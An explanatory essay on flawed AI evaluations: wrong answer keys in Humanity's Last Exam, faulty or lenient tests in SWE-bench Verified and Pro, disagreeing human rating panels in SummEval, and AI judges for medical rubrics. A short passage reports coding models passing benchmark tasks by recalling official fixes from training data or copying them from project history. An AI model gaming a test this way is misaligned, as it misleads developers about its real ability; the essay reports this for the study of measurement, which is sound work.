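The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the exam with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they selected the questions. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on then-leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

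People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The reviewers mainly judged whether a question was precise, difficult and within the guidelines. They did not have to verify the contributor's solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors.

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong key and no model's answer ever matched a wrong key. All 3,500 would have passed the filter, making up 27% of the 13,000 questions that did. The real share may have been quite different, since contributors could revise a question and try again, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. But the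 filter raises the share of wrong keys, and raises it more when the models are better, because fewer questions with correct keys get through.

### Three estimates of the error rate

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One of its agents and independent experts checked the answers. Published research directly contradicted the official answer for 29% of the questions, plus or minus 3.7 points. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

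One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an element physicists have made only a few atoms of. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases do not include it.

The exam's developers then organised their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. They estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counts against a question. For the whole public set, they estimated a rate of 15.4% after two audits of 200 questions each. Students from leading American universities solved the questions, and the organisers, question authors and auditors discussed every suspected error until they agreed.

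The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI argue that a lone objector is often mistaken. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily look up. This is a good argument for having several reviewers but a weaker defence of the questions, because readers have little reason to trust an answer key that other specialists cannot confirm.

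The gap between 18% and 25% comes entirely from the rule for combining the experts' opinions. To see how large this effect can be, suppose 15% of the answer keys are wrong and three experts check each question independently. Each expert objects to 80% of the wrong keys and mistakenly objects to 5% of the right ones.

| A question counts as faulty if | Share of questions counted |
|---|---|
| at least one expert objects | 27% |
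| at least two experts object | 14% |
| all three experts object | 8% |

The keys and the experts are the same in every row. Nearly half of the questions that the first rule counts as faulty are sound, and the last rule misses about half of the wrong keys. A reader who sees only one of the figures, "27% of the answers are wrong" or "8% of the answers are wrong", cannot tell that both could describe the same exam.

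FutureHouse's margin of 3.7 points does not account for this choice of rule, which alone moved the developers' own estimate by 7 points. The margin also differs from the ordinary sampling margin, which would be about 5 points for 29% of 321 questions.

### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In the first stage, outside experts separately judged each question, its answer and the accompanying solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, mainly to flag questions where their answers consistently contradicted the key. A second group of experts then decided which questions were sound without changes, and accepted 668.

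In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and a final group chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" category because the experts could not settle whether they were valid. Some revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score, so the 46% of questions that were revised is not the share with wrong keys.

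One wrong key was for a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. The question was what fraction of the draft the first model would accept if the two models were identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because the hardware might round numbers differently when drafting and when checking. Under the algorithm the fraction is exactly 1, so the key penalised models that applied it correctly.

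Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five runs. The figures below come from their main results table, which leaves out the eighth model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer they had changed.

| Accuracy (%) | All, original | All, repaired | Revised only, original | Revised only, repaired |
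|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

All seven models gained between 8 and 12 points overall. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained less than most, so these figures show no sign that the repairs favoured it. However, AI models helped to identify suspect questions and suggest repairs, which could have shifted the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but nobody has measured how much the models' suggestions influenced them.

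A later audit of the exam's physics questions led to a larger increase in score. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt under the original grading. They excluded the questions they found faulty, which cut the set from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Those percentages are about 95 correct answers out of 202 and about 91 out of 116, so almost the whole gain came from removing questions the model had failed. Many of them deserved removal, but this kind of audit can only raise the score. If an expert wrongly rejected a hard but sound question, that failure no longer counted against the model. If the model had matched a wrong key by luck, nobody audited the question and the undeserved point stayed. The original score is therefore too low, but the new one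 may be somewhat too high.

The exam's developers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in its index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Error rates from audits of the original do not apply to the refined version, which needs its own audit.

### Software tests as answer keys

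Programming benchmarks avoid some of these problems because a computer can run a model's code to check whether it works. Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The project's tests, which the model never sees, then check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works.

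The tests were written for one particular fix, though, and may reject others that work equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report was about a setting that the software ignored. To pass the tests, a fix had to display a warning with the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

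OpenAI therefore hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

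Removing a task after a single objection makes sense when building a benchmark, because losing a good task does little harm. Using the same rule to measure how many of the original tasks were faulty would exaggerate the error rate.

Even this screening left many faults. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, so OpenAI investigated the tasks that models still failed. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

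- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description did not mention. One task from Pylint, a tool for checking code, required a new function with the name "get_annotation". A working fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.
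- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum for the whole benchmark because OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks. Some of those could have the opposite fault, with tests so lenient that they pass incomplete solutions. An audit of failures would seldom find such tests.

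If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it took the parameter from training data about a later version of the software. Part of the score therefore reflected what was in the models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

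### The replacement had the same problem

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, an outside auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The auditor mainly complained that the tests were too lenient. One task asked for a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. Another set of tests required a wrong answer. A function that checks whether a value is "not one of" a list should return "true" for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the tests accepted only "false".

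OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this second review found 249 faulty, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

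The engineers and the agents differed most on leniency. The engineers considered overly lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals could be too low. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested automatic warning signs on 373 multiple-choice questions, and the signs picked out only two to four of the nine that experts had judged faulty. The number of faulty questions is small, so the result shows only that filters can miss faults, not how many OpenAI's filter missed.

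Leading models scored as high as 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If the faulty tasks, about 30% of the total, had all been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%. Models must therefore have passed a good number of them, whether because the tests were lenient or because the models guessed a hidden requirement or already knew the official fix. The faults lower scores on some tasks and raise them on others, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger.

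If a test's expected answer is "false" when the right answer is "true", the test will reject a correct program every time. Repeating the test can reveal an unstable computer set-up, but someone has to compare the test with the task description to find a mistake in the expected answer.

### How wrong keys change a score

A short formula gives the size of the error. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, and let a be the model's true accuracy, assumed to be the same on questions with right and wrong keys. On the share 1 − e with a right key, the model gets credit when it is right, which happens at rate a. On the share e with a wrong key, it gets credit only when its answer matches the wrong key. Call that rate r. Then

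observed score = (1 − e) × a + e × r

Subtracting a from both sides gives the bias:

observed score − a = −e × (a − r)

If every disputed answer is a wrong key, e is the developers' 18%. A model that has a true accuracy of 90% and matches a wrong key 5% of the time would then have an expected score of 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.747, or about 75%. On 321 questions the standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 80%, and its upper end is ten points below the true accuracy.

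The 5% value for r is an assumption, but the physics audit suggests it is reasonable. If the models did equally well on the 116 retained questions before and after the audit, then of the 86 excluded questions, GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked correct on about 4, Claude Fable 5 on about 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 8, or between 5% and 9%. In the repaired exam's table, models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the revised questions. Those rates are less direct evidence, because some revisions corrected the question and kept a valid answer.

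The bias also depends on the model's true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 8% would lose only half a point to the same wrong keys, while one at 90% would lose 15 points. This helps explain why the faults attracted little attention at first. When the exam was new, o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o 2.7%, and correcting the keys would have hardly changed either score. As models improved, the same wrong keys became the main reason they lost marks.

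In the exam's paper, GPT-5 scores 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points. That margin reflects only the number of questions. If the disputed 15.4% of answers in the key were all wrong and GPT-5 matched 5% of them, its accuracy on the remaining questions would be about 29%, well above the interval's upper limit of 27%.

Human graders used in place of an answer key can also distort the score, because they sometimes reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar formula for this case. The observed score is the share of correct answers the graders accept times a, plus the share of wrong answers they accept times 1 − a, where a is the share of answers that are actually correct.

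### Whether the ranking survives

Developers sometimes reply that wrong keys affect every model, so the ranking is still valid even if the scores are too low. The formula shows when that is true. For two models,

observed gap = (1 − e) × (a₁ − a₂) + e × (r₁ − r₂)

If both models match wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero. The gap shrinks, but the better model still leads. With 18% wrong keys, a real lead of 10 points would appear as 8.2. The order can change if the weaker model matches wrong keys more often. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 50% and 47%, and the stronger one matches 5% of the wrong keys while the weaker one matches 20%. Their expected scores are 41.9% and 42.1%, which puts the weaker model slightly ahead.

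Such a difference could arise if the weaker model had seen the exam's answers in training, including the wrong ones, or if it tended to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys. Memorised answers are the greater danger for public benchmarks, because a developer can unintentionally raise a score this way.

On the full exam, the repairs by Zhai and colleagues separated two models that had tied but otherwise didn't change the order of the seven models in the table. On the revised questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The sound questions had kept the full ranking stable, so repairs might change the ranking more on an exam with a larger share of faulty questions. The ranking on the exam's physics questions also stayed the same when Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty ones.

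On PHYBench, another physics benchmark in the same audit, correction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 26.5% to 90.2% and moved it from last of three models to first. The main cause was the grading program, which gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different algebraic form from the answer key's. This favored models that happened to use the key's form, an advantage unrelated to physics. After the correction, all three models were within 3 points of each other on 87 questions, so the new order is little evidence of which model is better.

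Replacing a whole benchmark can change a ranking too. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied the official fix from a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro. But DeepSWE contains different tasks, so the change does not show how much of the old ranking was due to faulty tests.

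### Putting the audit's uncertainty into the result

An evaluator who knows e and r can turn the formula around to estimate the true accuracy:

a = (observed score − e × r) / (1 − e)

The result depends heavily on which audit the evaluator believes. For a model that scores 74.7% on the 321 chemistry and biology questions, with r at 5%, the three estimates give:

| Share of wrong keys | Estimated true accuracy |
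|---|---|
| 18% (developers' review) | 90% |
| 25% (one dissenting expert is enough) | 98% |
| 29% (FutureHouse) | 103% |

The last row implies that the model was right 103% of the time, which is impossible. Fewer than 29% of the keys may be wrong, the model may match wrong keys more than 5% of the time, or it may have been lucky with the questions. A score far above the ceiling implied by an audit is evidence that the audit's error rate is wrong or that answers leaked.

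Each audit also has sampling error if it covers only some of the questions. Suppose the 18% came from a separate random sample of 200 similar questions. The 18% would then have a standard error of 2.7 points, and near these values a one-point change in e changes the estimated accuracy by about one point. Combining this with the standard error of the score gives an interval of about 82% to 98% around the 90% estimate. The original interval of 70% to 80% was narrower only because it was calculated as if the key were perfect.

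Widening this interval to cover the disagreement between the 18% and 25% rules would be a mistake, because the rules define a faulty question differently and sampling more questions would not remove that difference. The report should name each rule, give its result, and say how the auditors chose which questions to check. A random sample supports an estimate for the whole benchmark, while an audit of failures gives at best a minimum number of faults.

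For readers who distrust the assumptions about r, a simpler presentation gives lower and upper bounds on accuracy. Suppose experts dispute 58 of the 321 answers and the model gets 237 of the other 263 right. Its accuracy is 74% if it was wrong on every disputed question and 92% if it was right on every one. Calculating these bounds doesn't require an estimate of how often the model matches a wrong key, but it does require the other 263 keys to be right. An auditor can check those keys by having experts solve a random sample of the questions without seeing the official answers.

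## Two human panels that agreed internally and contradicted each other

Experts can usually settle whether an answer key is wrong, because an exam question or a software bug has a solution they can look up or work out, but a news summary has no single correct version. Evaluators therefore use people's ratings as the reference labels and test an AI judge by how closely its scores follow them. This assumes that another competent panel would give similar ratings. In SummEval, a public collection of rated summaries, a second panel did the same work and gave very different ratings.

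### Eight ratings for every summary

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had 16 AI systems summarise the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (the article supports every statement), fluency (each sentence is well written) and relevance (the summary keeps the important content).

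One panel consisted of three experts who had written papers on summarisation. The other had five crowdworkers per summary, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The crowdworkers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, came from English-speaking countries and earned about $12 an hour. Both panels received the same instructions.

The crowdworkers rated once, but the experts had a second round in which they could see the others' scores and rechecked any of their own that were far from a colleague's. Before that round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. Afterwards, the experts' alpha was 0.71. They may have corrected real mistakes in the second round, or they may have been swayed by one another's scores, and either would raise alpha.

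When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each panel and compared the averages, the correlation was close to zero, so the experts' scores were almost no help in predicting the crowdworkers'. Three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover show the difference. The experts gave 5.0 for consistency to an accurate, well-written summary and 2.0 to one that said the incident "was caught on a manhole cover", while the crowdworkers gave them 3.8 and 3.4. A third summary repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

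### One AI judge, two verdicts on its quality

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined how this split affects tests of AI judges. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, scored all 1,600 summaries once, and Narayanan compared those same scores with each panel's average.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
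| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

This judge would seem fairly good to a developer who had hired only the experts and useless to one who had hired only the crowdworkers. The experts predict the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge does, so a judge that matched the experts more closely would not agree more with the crowdworkers.

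Many benchmarks merge all their human ratings into one reference label, which would have hidden the split. If the two panels' averages had equal spread and equal weight, the judge's correlation with the merged label for coherence would be about 0.41. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the judge is mediocre, without learning that its scores correlate quite well with one panel's ratings and hardly at all with the other's.

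### What each panel's ratings responded to

Each crowdworker's scores correlate at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowd's ratings are not random. Narayanan calculated how much of the variance in these ratings depends on which system wrote the summary and how much on which article it summarises. The ranges in this table cover the four qualities.

| Share of variance explained by | System | Article |
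|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowd's ratings | 0.6% to 1.2% | 11% to 16% |
| AI judge's scores | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Expected if ratings were random | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The last row is needed because any grouping explains some variance by chance, and grouping by 100 articles explains more than grouping by 16 systems. The experts clearly separated the systems, giving the best an average coherence rating of 4.18 and the worst 2.28. The crowd's ratings separated the systems no better than random numbers would, but they did differ from article to article. Crowdworkers may have been responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article share, such as how interesting the story was. Their ratings were consistent but nearly worthless for comparing systems, which is SummEval's purpose.

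Most of the variance in the crowd's averages is reliable, but the article explains at most 16% of it and the system explains almost none. Nobody has identified what explains the rest.

### Why correcting for rater noise does not help

Researchers know that human ratings are noisy, and they have a standard correction. It starts from the reliability of a single rater, which Narayanan estimated for coherence at 0.559 for an expert and 0.493 for a crowdworker. The average of k raters is more reliable than one rater:

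reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. Three experts reach 0.79 and five crowdworkers reach 0.83, and both figures are good by the usual standards. The second step estimates what the correlation between two sets of ratings would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

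Correcting the correlation between the two panels' coherence ratings for noise gives 0.040 / √(0.79 × 0.83), or about 0.05. The correction barely changes the result because the ratings had little noise in them. Hiring 50 crowdworkers per summary would raise their reliability to 0.98, but their correlation with the experts would still be about 0.04.

A developer usually has only one panel, and the correction is then misleading. A developer with only the crowd's ratings would see a reliable panel and a corrected correlation of 0.03 between the judge and that panel, and would blame the judge. A developer with only the experts' ratings would see a corrected correlation of 0.64 and no sign of a problem. The correction uses only the judge's correlation with the panel and the raters' agreement with one another, so it cannot account for a different panel with different standards.

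The table of variance shares is a better check, and it doesn't require a second panel. If the purpose is to rank systems and the ratings do not differ between systems, either the panel is unsuitable or the systems are equally good. However, an unsuitable panel can still pass this check. For example, ratings based only on length would differ between systems, because some systems write longer summaries than others.

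### Explanations that fail and one that remains open

Narayanan tested several simpler explanations of the gap:

- Careless crowdworkers would not predict one another's ratings. On relevance, a crowdworker matched the rest of the panel slightly better than an expert did (0.613 against 0.595).
- Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which an overall impression colours all four ratings. The crowd's four ratings do resemble one another more than the experts' do, but the panels' overall scores also correlate at only 0.068.
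- Length has little to do with the crowd's ratings, since its correlation with them is below 0.09 on every quality. The judge does favour certain lengths, but removing this influence lowers the average share of its variance explained by the system only from 39.5% to 36.9%.
- A weak judge might miss what the crowd saw. But across six Qwen2.5 models, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with some dips on the way, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

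The panels differed in both people and procedure, so the data cannot show whether expertise, the second round or something else caused the split.

A clerical error could also explain the contradiction. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still differ between articles, but the differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures, but this mix-up would not change those figures. Asking new crowdworkers to rate a few dozen of the summaries would be a cheap way to check for it.

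The result also comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Narayanan looked through 13 collections used to test AI judges, and only SummEval had everything needed to compare individual items this way. Earlier work in machine translation also found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

### Error or a difference in standards

Fabbri and colleagues treated the disagreement as error by the crowd and used only the experts' ratings from then on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, did the same and counted a summary as poor if the experts gave it 3 or less. When the crowd rated a summary's coherence as poor, the experts agreed 46% of the time. But the experts rated 41% of all summaries as poor on coherence, so flagging summaries at random would have done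 almost as well. Li and colleagues conclude that crowd ratings are not worth collecting as a substitute for expert ones, which is right if the goal is to measure expert opinion.

None of this shows that the experts are right about quality. The instructions said a fluent summary should have no capitalisation errors. The summaries in SummEval are entirely in lower case, yet the experts gave most systems an average fluency score above 4.7. They evidently ignored the missing capitals, which was sensible but departed from the instructions.

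An AI judge may not make the same allowance. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the same summaries. The models' alpha with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three of the qualities, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their rubric, which did not allow formatting problems, contributed to this. Alpha counts uniformly stricter marks as disagreement, so a judge that took a point or two off every summary could get a negative alpha while ranking the summaries much as the experts did. When they trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the models' internal activity, alpha rose to between 0.56 and 0.60, so the models had apparently encoded much of what the experts cared about, even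 though their scores did not reflect it.

However, a difference in strictness cannot explain the gap between the two human panels, because it would not affect the correlations in Narayanan's table. If the only difference were that the crowd rated every summary one point lower, its ratings would still rise and fall with the experts'.

More raters would average out random error, but if the panels have different standards, the developer has to choose one panel and name it in the report. A newspaper that wants accurate summaries has good reason to choose the experts. That reason doesn't apply to a company that wants to know what ordinary readers enjoy, but the company would need evidence that the crowd's ratings measure enjoyment before using them.

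### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single rater can also find more than one rating acceptable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such items. For example, a comment may be toxic under one interpretation of the instructions and harmless under another. Most rating forms allow only one choice, so the rater picks one and the other is not recorded.

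Suppose 100 people rate such a comment, and 40 choose "toxic" and 60 choose "not toxic". If everyone would accept only the label they chose, 40% consider "toxic" a reasonable label. If 18 of the 60 who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the figure is 58%. A website that removes comments when at least half of raters find the label reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the recorded votes are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these cases unless raters are told what to do when two answers fit.

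This affects the choice of an AI judge, because models and people may settle such cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including SummEval's. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the team's own method. On SummEval's fluency ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one standard measure, but choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

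The models marked every rating they judged reasonable, but the human data contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They varied that assumption over the range observed in the models, and the size of the loss depends on it. They still offer practical remedies, which are to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it or to let raters tick every reasonable answer. In their simulations, collecting both forced-choice and multiple-answer ratings for only 100 items worked almost as well as having full information.

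The fact that some summaries had more than one reasonable score probably doesn't explain the SummEval split on its own. If raters had chosen freely among those scores, they would have disagreed within their own panels too. To produce the split, each panel would have had to settle the unclear cases in its own consistent way.

### Testing whether a verdict moves when it should

Another way to test a judge is to change an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this in August with seven AI judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits, such as changes to the format, tone or order of clauses, were irrelevant to that question. Others were relevant because they made the claim broader or firmer. For example, an edit might extend the claim that a method "may improve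 performance" from one river basin to all basins, or delete the word "may".

Three people judged whether each edit made the claim too strong, without knowing which sentence had been edited. On average, two of them gave the same answer for 85% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues kept 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed. The test still depends on human labels, but "does this sentence claim more than the evidence supports?" is a narrower question than "how good is this, from 1 to 5?"

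Each judge gave a graded score, and Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. With these cut-offs, the judges' verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of irrelevant edits on average but changed on only 31.9% of relevant ones. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the relevant edits. Verdicts changed about 45% of the time when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", but only 21% of the time when it removed a hedge such as "may".

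The score on irrelevant edits is useless without the score on relevant ones. A program that answers "acceptable" to everything never changes its verdict, so it scores 100% on irrelevant edits and zero on relevant ones. A program that changes its verdict after every edit gets the opposite scores. Llama 4 Scout behaved much like the first program, changing its verdict on 2% of irrelevant edits and 9% of relevant ones.

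All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better. A judge may also detect a change but give the same verdict because its scale is too coarse to reflect the difference. The 31.9% figure is therefore a low estimate of what the judges detected.

Measuring agreement with human votes would not have revealed the weakness. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple program on surface features such as length and punctuation. It reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers, where guessing would reproduce 50%. A judge can therefore reach much of its agreement with people without assessing what the answers say.

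Researchers could run the same kind of test on people by inserting one false statement into a SummEval summary, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking new experts and new crowdworkers to rate both versions for consistency. If a panel's ratings were no lower for the altered version, the panel would not be measuring consistency, however well its members agreed.

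## Medical answers graded by rubric

Narrow questions, such as whether a claim goes further than its evidence, give evaluators less room to apply their own standards. HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, relies on this idea. It has 5,000 conversations in which a patient or health professional consults an AI system. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and an AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the system's reply meets each criterion. BiopharmaTrend reports 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

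### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In one example from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. In another, a reply loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. As in other rubric grading, the score for a conversation is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the highest possible total.

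Suppose a rubric awards 7, 5, 5 and 3 points for good content, for a maximum of 20, and deducts 8 points for harmful advice. A reply that earns the 7 points and one of the 5s scores 12/20, or 60%. If it also gives the harmful advice, it scores 4/20, or 20%. The judge's verdict on that one criterion therefore changes the conversation's score by 40 percentage points. The score for the whole test is the average over all conversations.

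Good content can offset harmful content in a rubric score. A reply that meets all four positive criteria and also gives the harmful advice scores 60%, the same as the harmless but incomplete one. Readers who care about safety therefore need a separate count of harmful replies. Agnoli and colleagues reported one after entering 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and grading the AI-written overviews above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made one.

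HealthBench is still in use, but OpenAI extended it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. According to *MDIA* (2026), the new test's 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations, and the best published score was 59.0%, by OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the test adjusts its scores for the length of a reply because length can influence an AI judge. In September OpenAI added a test of mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

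### The AI judge and the physicians

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and 94% of the cases were graded by exactly two physicians.

OpenAI used the macro F1 score to measure agreement. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of cases that both evaluators marked as met, divided by the sum of the numbers that each marked as met. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a program that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

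GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. If two evaluators pass the same share of cases, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases, which at a pass rate of 77% gives a kappa of about 0.36 and a macro F1 of 0.68. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 random examples and found almost the same macro F1, 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians.

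The judge agrees with physicians slightly more often than they agree with one another, but that does not make it a better grader. If two physicians each erred at random on 10% of cases, like the careless evaluators described earlier, they would agree 82% of the time. A judge that erred on only 5% of cases, always by being too lenient, would agree with each physician 86% of the time because it makes fewer errors than they do. It would still inflate every system's score.

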